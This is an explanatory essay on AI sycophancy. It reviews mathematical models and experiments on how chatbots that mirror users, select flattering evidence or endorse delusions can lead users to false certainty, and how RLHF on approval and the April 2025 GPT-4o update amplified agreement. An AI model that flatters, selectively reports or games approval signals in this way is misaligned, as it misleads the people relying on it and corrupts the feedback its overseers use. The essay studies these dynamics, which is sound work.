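She can't learn which explanation is right from the replies if she only ever says "sound". She could find out by sometimes saying "failing", because the impartial assistant would then agree 40% of the time and the mirroring one 73%. This is the opinion-shift test carried out within a conversation. But the simulated user says "failing" only in proportion to how strongly she believes it, so she tests the assistant less as she becomes more convinced of "sound".

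In the simulations, suspicious users reached false certainty much less often than trusting users, but still significantly more often than in the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From π = 0.6 upwards, their rate declined because they could detect the mirroring quickly.

Combining the two remedies produced a less intuitive result. A truthful bot misled suspicious users more often than a bot that invented evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces, and the figures for π = 1 support this. A bot that can invent evidence never disagrees with the user, which makes its agreeableness easier to detect. When an analyst calls the failing retailer sound, a truthful bot has to contradict her 36% of the time because it has no good news to give her, so it looks more independent than it is.

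These remaining risks are small. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart scale for suspicious users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for trusting ones. Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2% of suspicious users were certain and wrong after 50 rounds. There is a mathematical reason for this. If a user starts undecided, updates correctly and accurately understands how the assistant chooses its replies, she can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the values of π she considered possible.

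That protection depends on an accurate picture of how the chatbot chooses what to report, which real users don't have. The analyst doesn't know that her assistant either reports evidence at random or picks the most flattering claim. Someone who knows only that chatbots "can be sycophantic" can't tell how much to discount a given reply.

### Whether suspicion helps real people

Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chat transcripts show that they suspected flattery but carried on. Eugene Torres, an accountant who first used a chatbot for office work, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Two cases can't show how often suspicion fails to protect users, but a larger experiment also suggests that it can fail.

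In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They rated its moral trustworthiness 0.18 standard deviations lower, and its competence 0.11 lower, than people who saw no banner. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to repair the relationship. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect.

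The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The difference in how right people felt was 0.08 standard deviations in the hoped-for direction, with a margin of error that reaches 0.19, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The result is still a problem for the model's account of suspicion, in which a Bayesian user who trusts the assistant less must also give its replies less weight. The warned participants trusted the chatbot less without clearly reducing its influence on them. They felt just as understood by it as people who had no warning, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may work through that feeling.

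Konigsberg argues that suspicion also does not protect the people a user talks to afterwards. In an extended version of the simulation, each user then talked for ten rounds with a listener who took her at her word. At π = 0.8, listeners' average belief in the true answer was 9.8 percentage points lower after talking to a trusting user than it would have been if the user had consulted an impartial bot. After talking to a suspicious user, it was 9.4 points lower. Konigsberg calls this contagion and concludes that the suspicious user spreads a hidden bias.

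The figures have a less alarming explanation. A bot that always mirrors the user gives her no information about the truth, so her belief ends up, on average, at the 50% where it began. She misses what she would have learned from a better-informed colleague. If a suspicious analyst reports to her credit committee that she still doesn't know whether the retailer is financially sound, she hasn't misled the committee, but she has failed to help it, which matters if the bank was paying for an answer.

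### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a milder kind of mirroring. Their chatbot takes the user's hypothesis, *h\**, and gives her an example of what she would expect to see if it were true, instead of searching for the most flattering claim. The evidence *d* comes from *p*(*d* | *h\**), not from the real process she wants to understand.

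With evidence from the real process, a rational user gradually comes to favour whichever hypothesis predicts it best. If one of her hypotheses is correct, she eventually becomes certain of it. With evidence drawn from her own hypothesis, her average belief after a reply is exactly what it was before:

average of *p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*h*)

The loan figures show why. Suppose the analyst is 60% sure that the company is sound. If she says "sound", the assistant gives her good news with probability 3/5, and if she says "failing", with probability 2/5. The overall chance of good news is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Good news raises her belief to 69.2% and bad news lowers it to 50%, so on average it becomes

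0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.60

She has learned nothing, because the replies contain only what she already believed.

Although the analyst's belief stays the same on average, each reply moves it one way or the other, and over many rounds she drifts towards certainty. If she starts at 60%, she has a 60% chance of becoming certain that the company is sound and a 40% chance of becoming certain that it is failing, whatever its real condition. In a department of such analysts, the share who favoured the right answer would be no higher than at the start, but they would all be certain. A bank that tracked only their accuracy wouldn't notice a change, but its loan losses could still grow if the analysts lent more or checked less because they felt sure.

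### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people who see 2-4-6 tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by 2".

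The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions for different groups. If someone had guessed "goes up by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule. A third took even-number sequences from a random list, regardless of the person's guess. The default version ran the game with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

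| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply. People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, even though about 94% of them were wrong. The default chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses.

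The disconfirming chatbot may have done worse than the random one because it ruled out only the guess a person had just made. Someone who sees 2-8-14 can replace "goes up by 2" with "even numbers that go up by equal steps", which is still wrong. Random sequences could rule out several wrong rules at once. An assistant instructed to argue with the analyst might help her less than one that selects evidence independently of her view.

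Another group used a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. They did no worse than the group with the default chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery. The result also raises the question of whether the default chatbot was sycophantic at all, since it may have continued the pattern in a user's guess because that was the natural way to play. Batista and Griffiths list both this sort of explanation and training that rewards agreement. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two, but the effect on the user's beliefs is the same in both cases.

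Some comparisons are less certain than the fivefold difference. The share of people who found the rule didn't differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, although the chatbots' effects on confidence clearly differed. People with random sequences dropped out most often. About 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot. If none of the people who left would have found the rule, the true discovery rate with random sequences would be closer to 25% than 30%, which is still about four times the default rate. The puzzle was also abstract, lasted about five minutes and had nothing at stake.

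### From the models to a real assistant

In both models, a user can become certain of something false without being lazy, vain or bad at probability. An employer therefore wouldn't help the trusting user by giving her more practice with probability, because she already reasons perfectly from her assumptions. She needs to know how the assistant selects its evidence, or to get evidence that it didn't select.

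Neither model estimates how common the problem is. Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is between 50% and 70% in leading models, based on the SycEval benchmark. However, the benchmark's overall rate also counts justified changes of answer. A lower π would make a large difference, since the long-run chance of false certainty falls from 31% at π = 0.5 to about 3% at π = 0.1.

The user is also unusually isolated, since she hears from nobody else and never sees an outcome in 100 rounds. She receives one claim at a time, whereas real replies often contain several. If the model's truthful assistant had to report both pieces of its evidence, it couldn't choose between them and so couldn't mislead her. This may help explain why the lopsided advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which still included arguments on both sides, moved its 1,500 participants away from their initial leanings on average.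 Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

The models' most important simplification of a feedback loop between trust and mirroring is that π never changes. The assistant mirrors at the same rate in every round, however much the user trusts it. The trusting user's reliance is also fixed, since she gives every reply full weight from the start. Only her belief reinforces itself. As she becomes surer, she states the same view more often and hears more support for it. Ghosh and colleagues add a tipping point to this kind of loop, but their model still fixes the strength of the feedback.

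The more the assistant mirrors the suspicious user, the less she trusts it and the less it can influence her, which works against the loop. Her suspicion would protect her less if mirroring increased with her reliance, because she assumes that π is constant. If the assistant judged independently for its first 50 replies and only then began to mirror her, she would still count those replies as evidence that it could be trusted.

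## Finding the point at which the loop feeds itself

In a feedback loop, reliance and mirroring would both change, unlike in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The *loop gain* is the strength of the two links between them multiplied together, relative to the forces that pull reliance and mirroring back to their usual levels. A small disturbance dies out if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

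### An illustration with two variables

The following equations are an illustration, and the numbers in them are invented. Let *x* be a small rise in the analyst's reliance and *y* a small rise in the assistant's mirroring, both in percentage points above their usual levels. They change each month at the rates

x′ = −ax + by

y′ = −cy + dx

The analyst drifts back to her old checking habits at rate *a*, perhaps because a colleague finds a mistake. Mirroring fades at rate *c*, for instance as old notes drop out of the assistant's memory. The user link has strength *b* and the model link has strength *d*.

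Suppose *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.2. If mirroring stays 10 points above its usual level, reliance settles 10 × 0.3/0.5 = 6 points higher. If reliance stays 6 points higher, mirroring settles 6 × 0.2/0.2 = 6 points higher. One trip round the loop turns 10 points of mirroring into 6, so the loop gain is

(b/a) × (d/c) = bd/ac = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6

Now suppose a product update gives the assistant a longer memory, and *d* doubles to 0.4. The same 6 points of reliance now produce 12 points of mirroring. The loop gain is 1.2, and disturbances grow because *bd* exceeds *ac*. The table shows what happens to a one-off 10-point rise in mirroring if reliance starts at its usual level:

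| Loop gain | Mirroring after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model link) | 5.5 points | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 13.5 |

For the first three months, mirroring falls in every row, because reliance takes time to respond. Someone running a short trial could easily mistake the loop that feeds itself for one that is dying out.

A loop gain below 1 can still cause harm if the original cause is permanent. Suppose an update would permanently raise mirroring by 4 points if reliance didn't respond. With a loop gain of 0.6, successive trips around the loop raise mirroring by a total of 4 + 2.4 + 1.44 + … = 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10 points, and reliance ends up 6 points higher. An employer who saw both rise together over a year would have found a loop, but not necessarily one in which they could keep rising without another outside cause.

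### Saturation, two stable points and hysteresis

Growth must eventually stop, because nobody can accept more than all of an assistant's answers. Suppose *x* and *y* are now fractions of the largest possible rise, and each link weakens as its target approaches that limit, so that *by* becomes *by*(1 − *x*) and *dx* becomes *dx*(1 − *y*). If the loop gain starts at 1.2, growth stops at a new, fairly mild stable point, where reliance has risen by 6% of the possible amount and mirroring by 11%. If *d* later falls back to 0.2, both return to their usual levels.

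Returning to an earlier state can be much harder when a system has two stable points under the same conditions. This requires a link that is weak at first, strong in the middle and weak again near the limit. For example, the analyst might keep checking through several agreeable drafts and then stop almost completely. The loop gain would be below 1 while she checked nearly everything, above 1 as her checking fell, and below 1 again once she checked almost nothing. Both habits would then be stable, and which one she had would depend on her history. Undoing the change that tipped her into the new habit doesn't bring the old one back, an effect called *hysteresis*.

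Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, finds hysteresis in a model of one person and one tool. Competence grows with the work people do themselves and shrinks with the work they hand over. The temptation to hand work over rises sharply once competence falls below a threshold. On a scale where 1 means the tool is always available, someone who never learned the task becomes dependent once availability exceeds about 0.38, while a well-trained person stays independent until about 0.87. Once the trained person becomes dependent, competence returns only if availability falls far below that level. Two people with the same access can therefore differ, one dependent and the other competent, because of how much they learned before the tool arrived.

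*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the return path for a whole population. In the model, people choose between working alone and using AI, and tend to copy those who do better. Skill decays in AI users, which makes working alone less rewarding. A crowding effect works against this, since AI output is worth less when everyone's looks alike. On a scale where a fully skilled person working alone earns 1, most people work alone until the benefit of AI reaches 0.925. According to the model's equations, adoption then jumps from about 5% of people to nearly all of them. If the AI later becomes less useful, most people keep using it until its benefit falls to 0.325, because they no longer have the skill to do well without it.

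Those figures assume that people change how they work much faster than their skills change. When habits last longer, people who work alone stay more skilled than average, which weakens the lock-in.

In both models, the AI never changes, so hysteresis can occur without a model link. If a bank switched off its assistant's memory and staff still didn't return to checking, they might have forgotten how to check well. The evidence for two stable states in real users is thin. Krakauer rates the support as moderate and indirect, and it comes from correlational findings, such as a cycle of growing dependence on automation in aviation.

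### Conviction that feeds on itself

Ghosh and colleagues model a loop in which the only moving quantity is the user's conviction, *H*. They measure it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the user favours a delusional view over an objective one. An undecided user has *H* = 0, and one who is 90% sure of the delusional view has *H* = 2.2. For a user who, left alone, would favour neither view,

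H′ = aH − 2r sinh H

Here *a* is the feedback gain, which is the assistant's echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. It is not the rate *a* in the illustration. Without the assistant, the user would switch from either view to the other at rate *r*, and this switching pulls them back towards indecision. The function sinh *H* = (e^H − e^−H)/2 is almost the same as *H* when *H* is small but grows much faster when *H* is large.

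Close to indecision, the equation is therefore roughly H′ = (a − 2r)H. A slight lean fades if *a* is less than 2*r* and grows if *a* is more, so the loop gain is *a*/2*r*. As conviction rises, the pull back eventually catches up and growth stops. With *r* = 0.5 the threshold is *a* = 1, and the user settles at these levels:

| Feedback gain (*a*) | Stable values of *H* | Confidence in the favoured view |
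|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 0.54 or −0.54 | 63% |
| 1.2 | 1.06 or −1.06 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.18 or −2.18 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.84 or −2.84 | 94% |

Crossing the threshold barely changes the user's confidence at first, and lowering *a* again returns it along the same path. In this balanced case, the model has two stable points above the threshold but no hysteresis as the gain changes.

Hysteresis appears when outside evidence pushes against the belief. The model represents a steady stream of evidence as a constant subtracted from H′. With *a* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, a stream weaker than about 0.90 never lowers a 90% conviction below 79%, and the conviction recovers when the evidence stops. A slightly stronger stream moves the user to the opposite view, where they stay after it stops. In this model, someone who has moved only from 90% to 80% could easily seem stubborn but may be close to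 giving up the belief.

The threshold at *a* = 2*r* also applies only to a perfectly balanced user. Suppose the user moves towards the delusional view at rate *r*₁ = 0.6 and away from it at rate *r*₂ = 0.4, so that without the assistant they would be 60% sure of it. At *a* = 1, where the balanced user is still undecided, this user settles at 82%. A stable state on the objective side doesn't exist until *a* reaches about 1.68, so below that level the user ends up favouring the delusion wherever they start. A slight lean matters more here than whether the gain is just above or just below 1. (Anyone extending the model to unequal rates should start from the equation for H′, because the printed formula for its energy landscape omits the term (*r*₂ − *r*₁)*H*.)

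Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, also find a threshold in a product. One AI and *N* − 1 users estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps taking fresh, unbiased measurements and also learns from the AI, which in turn learns from all the users. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group locks into a false answer when

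(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The cause is correlation neglect. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. Confidence then grows faster than new measurements can correct it. Simulated groups converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 groups locked into a false value when it was 1.1.

The condition is much easier to meet when many people share one AI. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With one analyst and her own assistant, at least one of them must give the other's belief more weight than its own. Qiu and colleagues add that people probably give less weight to a source that pools the beliefs of a very large group, which would raise the number of users needed.

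### The trust trap

The paper that describes the "trust trap", *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, is about personal values, but its equations fit any standard that can go out of date. Suppose online competition changes which retailers are good credit risks. Let *E* be the standard that now predicts repayment, *V* the analyst's own standard, and *M* the assistant's record of hers. Leaving out other people's influence and random variation,

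V′ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M′ = λ(V − M)

The assistant moves her towards her recorded standard at rate α, and experience moves her towards the current standard at rate *w*. The record moves towards her position at rate λ.

By these equations, the loop gain is α/(α + *w*). It is always below 1 as long as she learns anything from experience, so a gap between her standard and the right one eventually closes. It may take a long time, though. With the paper's default values of *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a single user and assistant would behave as follows:

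| AI's pull on the user (α) | Loop gain | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change | User's lag behind a steadily changing standard | AI record's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 25 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 80 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

As the last column shows, the record is always 10 steps behind the user, however far both have fallen behind the world. This causes the trap because people in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them, and the match looks just as good when the user is 120 steps out of date as when she is 20. In a 150-step simulation of a large, sudden change, users with α = 0.5 kept using the AI heavily while their values stayed badly out of date.

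Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding part of the mismatch that remains. The chance that someone uses the assistant is

P = exp(−γ(1 − s)(V − M)²)

where γ is sensitivity to mismatch and *s* is the share of the squared mismatch that sycophancy conceals. With the default γ = 5, a mismatch of 0.5 would reduce use to 29% if the user saw all of it. If sycophancy concealed 80% of it, use would be 78%.

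The paper describes trust, heavy use and AI influence as a positive feedback loop, but in its equations, heavier use doesn't increase the AI's influence. The model holds α, the assistant's pull on the user, constant. It also holds *s* constant, so users who rely more on the assistant don't receive more sycophancy. Heavier use does lower the user's success, because the assistant carries out more tasks with an outdated record.

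Letting α grow with use wouldn't by itself push the loop gain above 1 either, since α/(α + *w*) stays below 1 as long as *w* is positive. A fall in *w* is the greater risk. If the analyst learned from experience a tenth as fast (*w* = 0.005), the time to close half the gap with an α = 0.1 assistant would rise from 25 steps to about 275. At *w* = 0, the loop gain is exactly 1 and the gap never closes. An analyst who has stopped reading supplier news and won't see an outcome for two years has a *w* close to zero, even if the assistant's influence on her hasn't changed.

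In an extension of the model, the standard itself can drift towards what people believe, as it might if a bank rewrote its lending policy to match its analysts' recent memos. If the policy adapts to the memos at the same rate as analysts learn from experience, the standard changes at half the speed that outside events alone would cause. An assistant with α = 0.5 slows it to a seventh. The analysts and the policy may then agree more and more closely while both respond less to what is happening to retailers.

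### When colleagues stop checking

In Biswas (2026), *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, the feedback runs between users. The simulation has 400 people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Checking reveals how good the answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives a weaker and rosier impression, so people who check less also learn less about the AI. Seeing others accept answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive, by an amount *s* multiplied by the share of their contacts who did it last time. (This *s* is the strength of social proof and has no connection with sycophancy.)

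With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 reduced checking from 29% of tasks to 0.2%. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although neither the AI's quality nor the users' ability had declined. The overreliance scale counts each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right answer accepted unchecked as 0.5.

Biswas also tested the effect of people learning from each other's experience. This made their trust more alike but left overreliance at 0.30–0.31 in all four network designs. When people could also be swayed by seeing others skip checks, overreliance rose to about 0.51 in all four. In a bank, sharing stories about the assistant's successes and failures might therefore have quite different effects from letting everyone see that nobody checks its memos.

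A simplified version of the model shows where a tipping point could come from. If *u* is the share of people who accept answers unchecked, it settles where

u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *c* is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how sharply people respond to differences in advantage. The loop gain is θ*su*(1 − *u*), which is highest when half the people skip checks, so it can exceed 1 only if θ*s* is greater than 4.

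With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, the highest possible gain is 1.5. If *c* is 0.30, the office can be stable with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked. If *c* drops below about 0.26, perhaps because deadlines get tighter, the careful state disappears and the share jumps to about 96%. Relaxing the deadlines until *c* is 0.30 again doesn't reverse this, because careful work returns only when *c* rises above about 0.34.

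The full simulation never jumped like this, even with θ = 30. It reached the same result whether initial trust was low or high, so it showed no hysteresis. Biswas attributes the smooth change to differences between people, chance, and shifts in the advantage of care as people learn. An office could therefore lose the habit of checking through feedback without a sudden collapse that a manager would notice.

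### What real conversations add

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents the only model here that estimates both directions of influence from real conversations. It uses 390,447 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers estimated how much a delusional message from the person or the chatbot raised the odds of another from either of them, and how quickly that effect faded.

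The model fitted the data significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, with a half-life of 0.46 of the chatbot's turns. The chatbot's influence on the user started weaker but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 of the user's turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had a half-life of 2.52 turns and was, on average, the largest of the four influences. In the two-variable illustration, this persistence corresponds to a small *c*. Mirroring that fades slowly raises the loop gain even if neither link becomes stronger, so a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies could help sustain a loop that its user started.

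The evidence is observational, and something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could have driven both sides of the conversation. Many of the users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates don't describe ordinary users. The labelling model also read the three preceding messages. It may sometimes have labelled a reply as delusional because of what came just before it, which would exaggerate short-term influence.

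Mehta and colleagues' results support a loop in what people and chatbots say. But they let the strength of each link differ between people and not over time, so their results can't show whether a chatbot became more likely to mirror someone who had come to rely on it.

### Choosing between the models

The models differ most in what they allow to change:

| Model | What changes | What stays fixed | What was fitted to data |
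|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Conviction | Echo and liking for flattery | Nothing |
| Qiu and colleagues | Beliefs of the users and the AI | How much they trust each other | Nothing in the threshold model |
| *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* | The user's values, the AI's record of them, use of the AI | Sycophancy and the AI's pull on the user | Nothing |
| Biswas | Trust and checking | AI quality and the network | Nothing |
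| Krakauer | Reliance and competence | The tool | The rate at which unused skills fade |
| Frigerio and colleagues | AI use and skill | AI performance | Nothing |
| Mehta and colleagues | Delusional statements by the user and the chatbot | Each person's link strengths | All the model's parameters |

None of these seven models lets reliance and mirroring both change. The trust-trap model comes closest, since use of the AI depends on how well the AI matches the user, and the AI keeps updating its record. But the AI's tendency to flatter doesn't depend on how much the user checks its output.

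Ghosh and colleagues cite another candidate, Gallacher's *When conformity becomes structural* (2026), whose subtitle describes a coupled feedback loop between agentic AI and "principal overconfidence". A principal is the person an agent acts for, so the title suggests that the AI's conformity and its user's confidence may both change. Ghosh and colleagues describe the paper as extending the work of Chandra and colleagues and using heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how users move between states. Their description doesn't establish whether reliance, as distinct from confidence, is one of the paper's variables.

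The best model for a particular case depends on what seems to be changing. The conviction model suits one person who is growing more certain, and the simulation of social proof suits an office where checking is becoming less common. If staff can no longer do the work unaided, the skill models are more relevant. The analyst's reliance and the assistant's mirroring may both be rising, so the two-variable equations are the simplest starting point there, but someone would have to measure their coefficients. The hardest coefficient to obtain is *d*, the rise in mirroring caused by a rise in reliance, which none of these models estimates.

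## Following the loop through retraining and product updates

The analyst can also influence future versions of her assistant, because developers train new models partly on how people responded to old ones. If she clicks thumbs-up on a draft, the developer has a record that she liked it. If she signs a memo that the assistant wrote, her bank has another example of a credit decision and may train its next model on thousands of these examples. Neither record shows whether the retailer repaid its loan.

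### From approval to agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes a model more likely to agree with users who are wrong. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A separate program, called a *reward model*, learns to score replies so that the scores predict these choices. In the most common version, the chance that people prefer a reply with score *r*₁ to one with score *r*₂ is

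1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring reply. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well without straying too far from how it wrote before. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

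Suppose the analyst wrongly calls a retailer sound. Some of the assistant's possible replies agree with her and the rest correct her. The rule above then gives

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average e^(βr) of agreeing replies) / (average e^(βr) of correcting replies)

If the assistant starts out agreeing 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, training with β = 2 raises agreement to 40% and training with β = 4 raises it to 65%. If the correcting replies score 0.5 higher instead, training with β = 2 lowers agreement to 8%. Training makes whichever kind of reply scores higher more common, so it increases agreement only when agreeing replies score higher.

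Shapira and colleagues express the general result as a covariance: agreement rises when agreeing replies tend to have higher values of e^(βr). For light training this simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β × a(1 − a) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

where *a* is the starting chance of agreement. The term *a*(1 − *a*) is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees, so training has the most effect where the model was undecided. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern within conversations, where models gave way more often on questions they had answered inconsistently.

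Heavier training can have the opposite effect from lighter training. Suppose 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and 5% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming, while every correcting reply scores 1. Agreeing replies then average only 0.15. Starting from 20% agreement, training with β = 0.5 lowers the rate to 15%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 42%, because it favours the few charming replies so strongly. A developer who tried the lighter training first would have expected the heavier training to lower agreement too.

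### Why raters might prefer agreement

The reward model learns from people's choices between replies. If it can fit those choices exactly, agreeing replies get a higher average score than correcting ones whenever the log-odds of people preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one average above zero. Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose one correction loses 60–40 to each of nine agreeing replies but beats a tenth, absurd one 99–1. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09, so the correction scores slightly higher than the agreeing replies' average.

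Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. This is the case when users click a thumbs-up button.

Their model doesn't include how carefully raters check, which reliance on AI could affect. Suppose raters who check the facts prefer a wrong but agreeable reply 20% of the time, and raters who don't check prefer it 60% of the time. If half of them check, raters choose the agreeable reply 40% of the time overall, and training with β = 2 lowers agreement from 20% to 10%. If only a tenth check, they choose it 56% of the time, and the same training raises agreement from 20% to 29%. At these rates, training increases agreement whenever fewer than a quarter of raters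 check. Less checking would then lead to more mirroring in the next version, and if people trusted that version more, they might check even less.

Mirroring can also rise from version to version even if users don't change. If agreeing replies always score 0.5 higher, two rounds of training with β = 2 raise agreement from 20% to 40% and then to 65%. An employer who saw more mirroring after every update would need to know whether staff had also changed how they rated or checked replies.

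Shapira and colleagues tested how often real scores favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others.

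So the scores favoured correction on most questions, and training on them needn't make a model more sycophantic overall. Still, a version of the chatbot that had gone through full RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it. But a chatbot can improve on most facts while getting worse on a substantial minority, which an average over all questions would hide.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

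OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update, tested it and withdrew it.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.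 It called this an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

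The trial judged the model by ratings, preferences and usage, but OpenAI had just trained the model partly on ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well whether or not its answers had improved. This weakness matters for any feedback loop. A bank would make the same mistake if it trained an assistant on its analysts' approval and then surveyed those analysts to judge the assistant's quality.

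By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

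The episode is good evidence for part of the model link, because the approval of many users probably helped make a widely used model more agreeable. It isn't evidence of a complete loop, because the update was in full use for only a few days, too short for people to come to rely on it more and for their new habits to influence another round of training. User feedback also helped end the episode. Many people can tell when flattery is this crude, so a subtler change might have lasted longer.

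### What later models achieved

When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. Shapira and colleagues calculated a related remedy but have not tested it in training. They show that the smallest adjustment that stops training from increasing agreement with false views is to subtract a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies. If agreeing replies score 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to recognise agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by leaving something out.

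OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In an early trial, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. If the scores used in training and testing came from similar graders, the model may partly have learned to produce replies that those graders score well. Even so, the results show that retraining can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

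User preferences soon influenced the product again. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying subscribers said they needed more time to switch and preferred its style and warmth. According to OpenAI (2026), this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A model can sound warm without changing the content of its answers. But the people who asked for GPT-4o back were a self-selected group, and a developer who listens mainly to such groups could conclude that users like warmth when they actually like being agreed with.

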